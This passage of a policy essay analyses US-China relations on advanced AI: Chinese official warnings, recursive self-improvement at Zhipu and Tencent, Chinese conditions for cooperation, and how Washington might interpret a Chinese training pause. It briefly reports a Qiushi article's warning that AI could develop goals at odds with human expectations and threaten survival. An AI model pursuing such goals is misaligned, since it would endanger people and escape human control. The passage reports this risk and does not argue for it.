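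A stronger warning followed in November, in an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the article warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, an American researcher on Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on such a risk in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

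Chinese companies are also pursuing recursive self-improvement. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The Party journal's warning did not visibly make either company more cautious.

The framework and the *Qiushi* article suggest that officials take the dangers of AI more seriously than the newspapers' attacks on Amodei imply. But an official might agree with every technical claim in Amodei's essay and still expect American companies to exploit any Chinese restraint. Agreeing might even make the official more afraid of falling behind, because a rival that automated AI research first could become impossible to catch.

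The articles may also have been written for foreign readers, since China Daily and the English edition of Global Times are aimed partly at foreigners and the articles appeared days before a summit at which both governments wanted concessions. An analyst in a Chinese ministry could have reached a milder conclusion about the companies, but nothing public shows that anyone did. The history of the Soviet biological weapons program suggests that such an analyst might not be listened to.

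### What would persuade them

Some Chinese commentators have stated conditions, including two that the state broadcaster CCTV published shortly before the September talks and that the Center for American Progress quotes in translation. One was that the talks should distinguish real security threats from technological competition. The other was that America should prove that any rules are "equally effective against its own companies", for instance by investigating them and submitting them to outside audits.

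The Center for American Progress thinks America already meets most of the second condition. State attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, Illinois will require independent audits of the most advanced models from 2028, and Washington had restricted the release of American models but not of Chinese ones. Other Chinese critics did not set conditions, but their complaints imply some:

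| Complaint | Who made it | What would answer it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The companies call for a slowdown while they expand | Global Times, Fudan University | A delay that visibly costs the companies time | Both companies reported delays, but outsiders could confirm little about them |
| America restricts chips while it calls for cooperation | Xiang Ligang, Global Times | A pause without new chip controls, or with looser ones | Washington had tightened the controls |
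| Americans write the rules and invite China later | China Daily | Rules that both governments draft | The governments had agreed to talk, but the follow-up was uncertain |
| America would limit Chinese companies more than its own | CCTV | Investigations and outside audits of American companies | Anthropic had admitted METR's evaluators, and six companies had accepted outside auditors in a voluntary accord |
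| The two countries have no common definition of an AI accident | Gong Ke | An agreed list of incidents that each must report | No list had been published |

A longer or more expensive pause would address only the complaint about expansion. The other complaints are about what America does to China at the same time, and who writes the rules.

The demand for looser chip controls is weak evidence that they would make China trust America, because China would want more chips either way. Gong's request for mandatory incident reports is more credible because, if both countries required them, Chinese laboratories would also have to disclose their accidents.

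### How Washington would read a Chinese pause

Suppose Beijing announced that Chinese laboratories would stop their largest training runs for six months but keep their chips and staff. American officials would first ask whether the laboratories could have continued those runs. Chinese developers have far fewer advanced chips than American developers do, so a hostile China might stop large runs because it couldn't do them well.

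Washington has already had to interpret apparent restraint by China. Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced that they may buy under license. AsiaOne reports that Bessent attributes this to China's effort to build its own chips. He does not see it as a sign that China is content to hold back. He may well be right, but rivals could explain a pause in training in a similar way.

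A Chinese pause would also set China back less than an American pause of the same length would set back the United States, if American laboratories kept working. Chinese developers could study the new American models and copy part of the progress once they resumed. American officials would expect this, since on 8 September three government agencies formally accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of distillation. According to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

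Tests have consistently placed Chinese models months behind American ones, yet Qian writes that many people in Washington suspect China has a hidden advantage, or treat its official plans as if it had already carried them out. Someone who thinks this way could easily see a public pause by China as cover for a secret program.

Beijing can give its companies orders more easily than Washington can, so a pause by the Chinese government might cover more of the industry than any promise from Anthropic or OpenAI would. But American officials would worry that the same power could help Beijing keep a program secret.

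A Chinese pause might still change American behavior even if it changed few opinions about China. Chan thinks Trump was willing to discuss AI with Beijing partly because he was confident that America was ahead. A six-month Chinese pause would widen the American lead and could make him more willing to talk. But if Qian is right that no lead feels large enough, American laboratories would use the six months to extend their lead.
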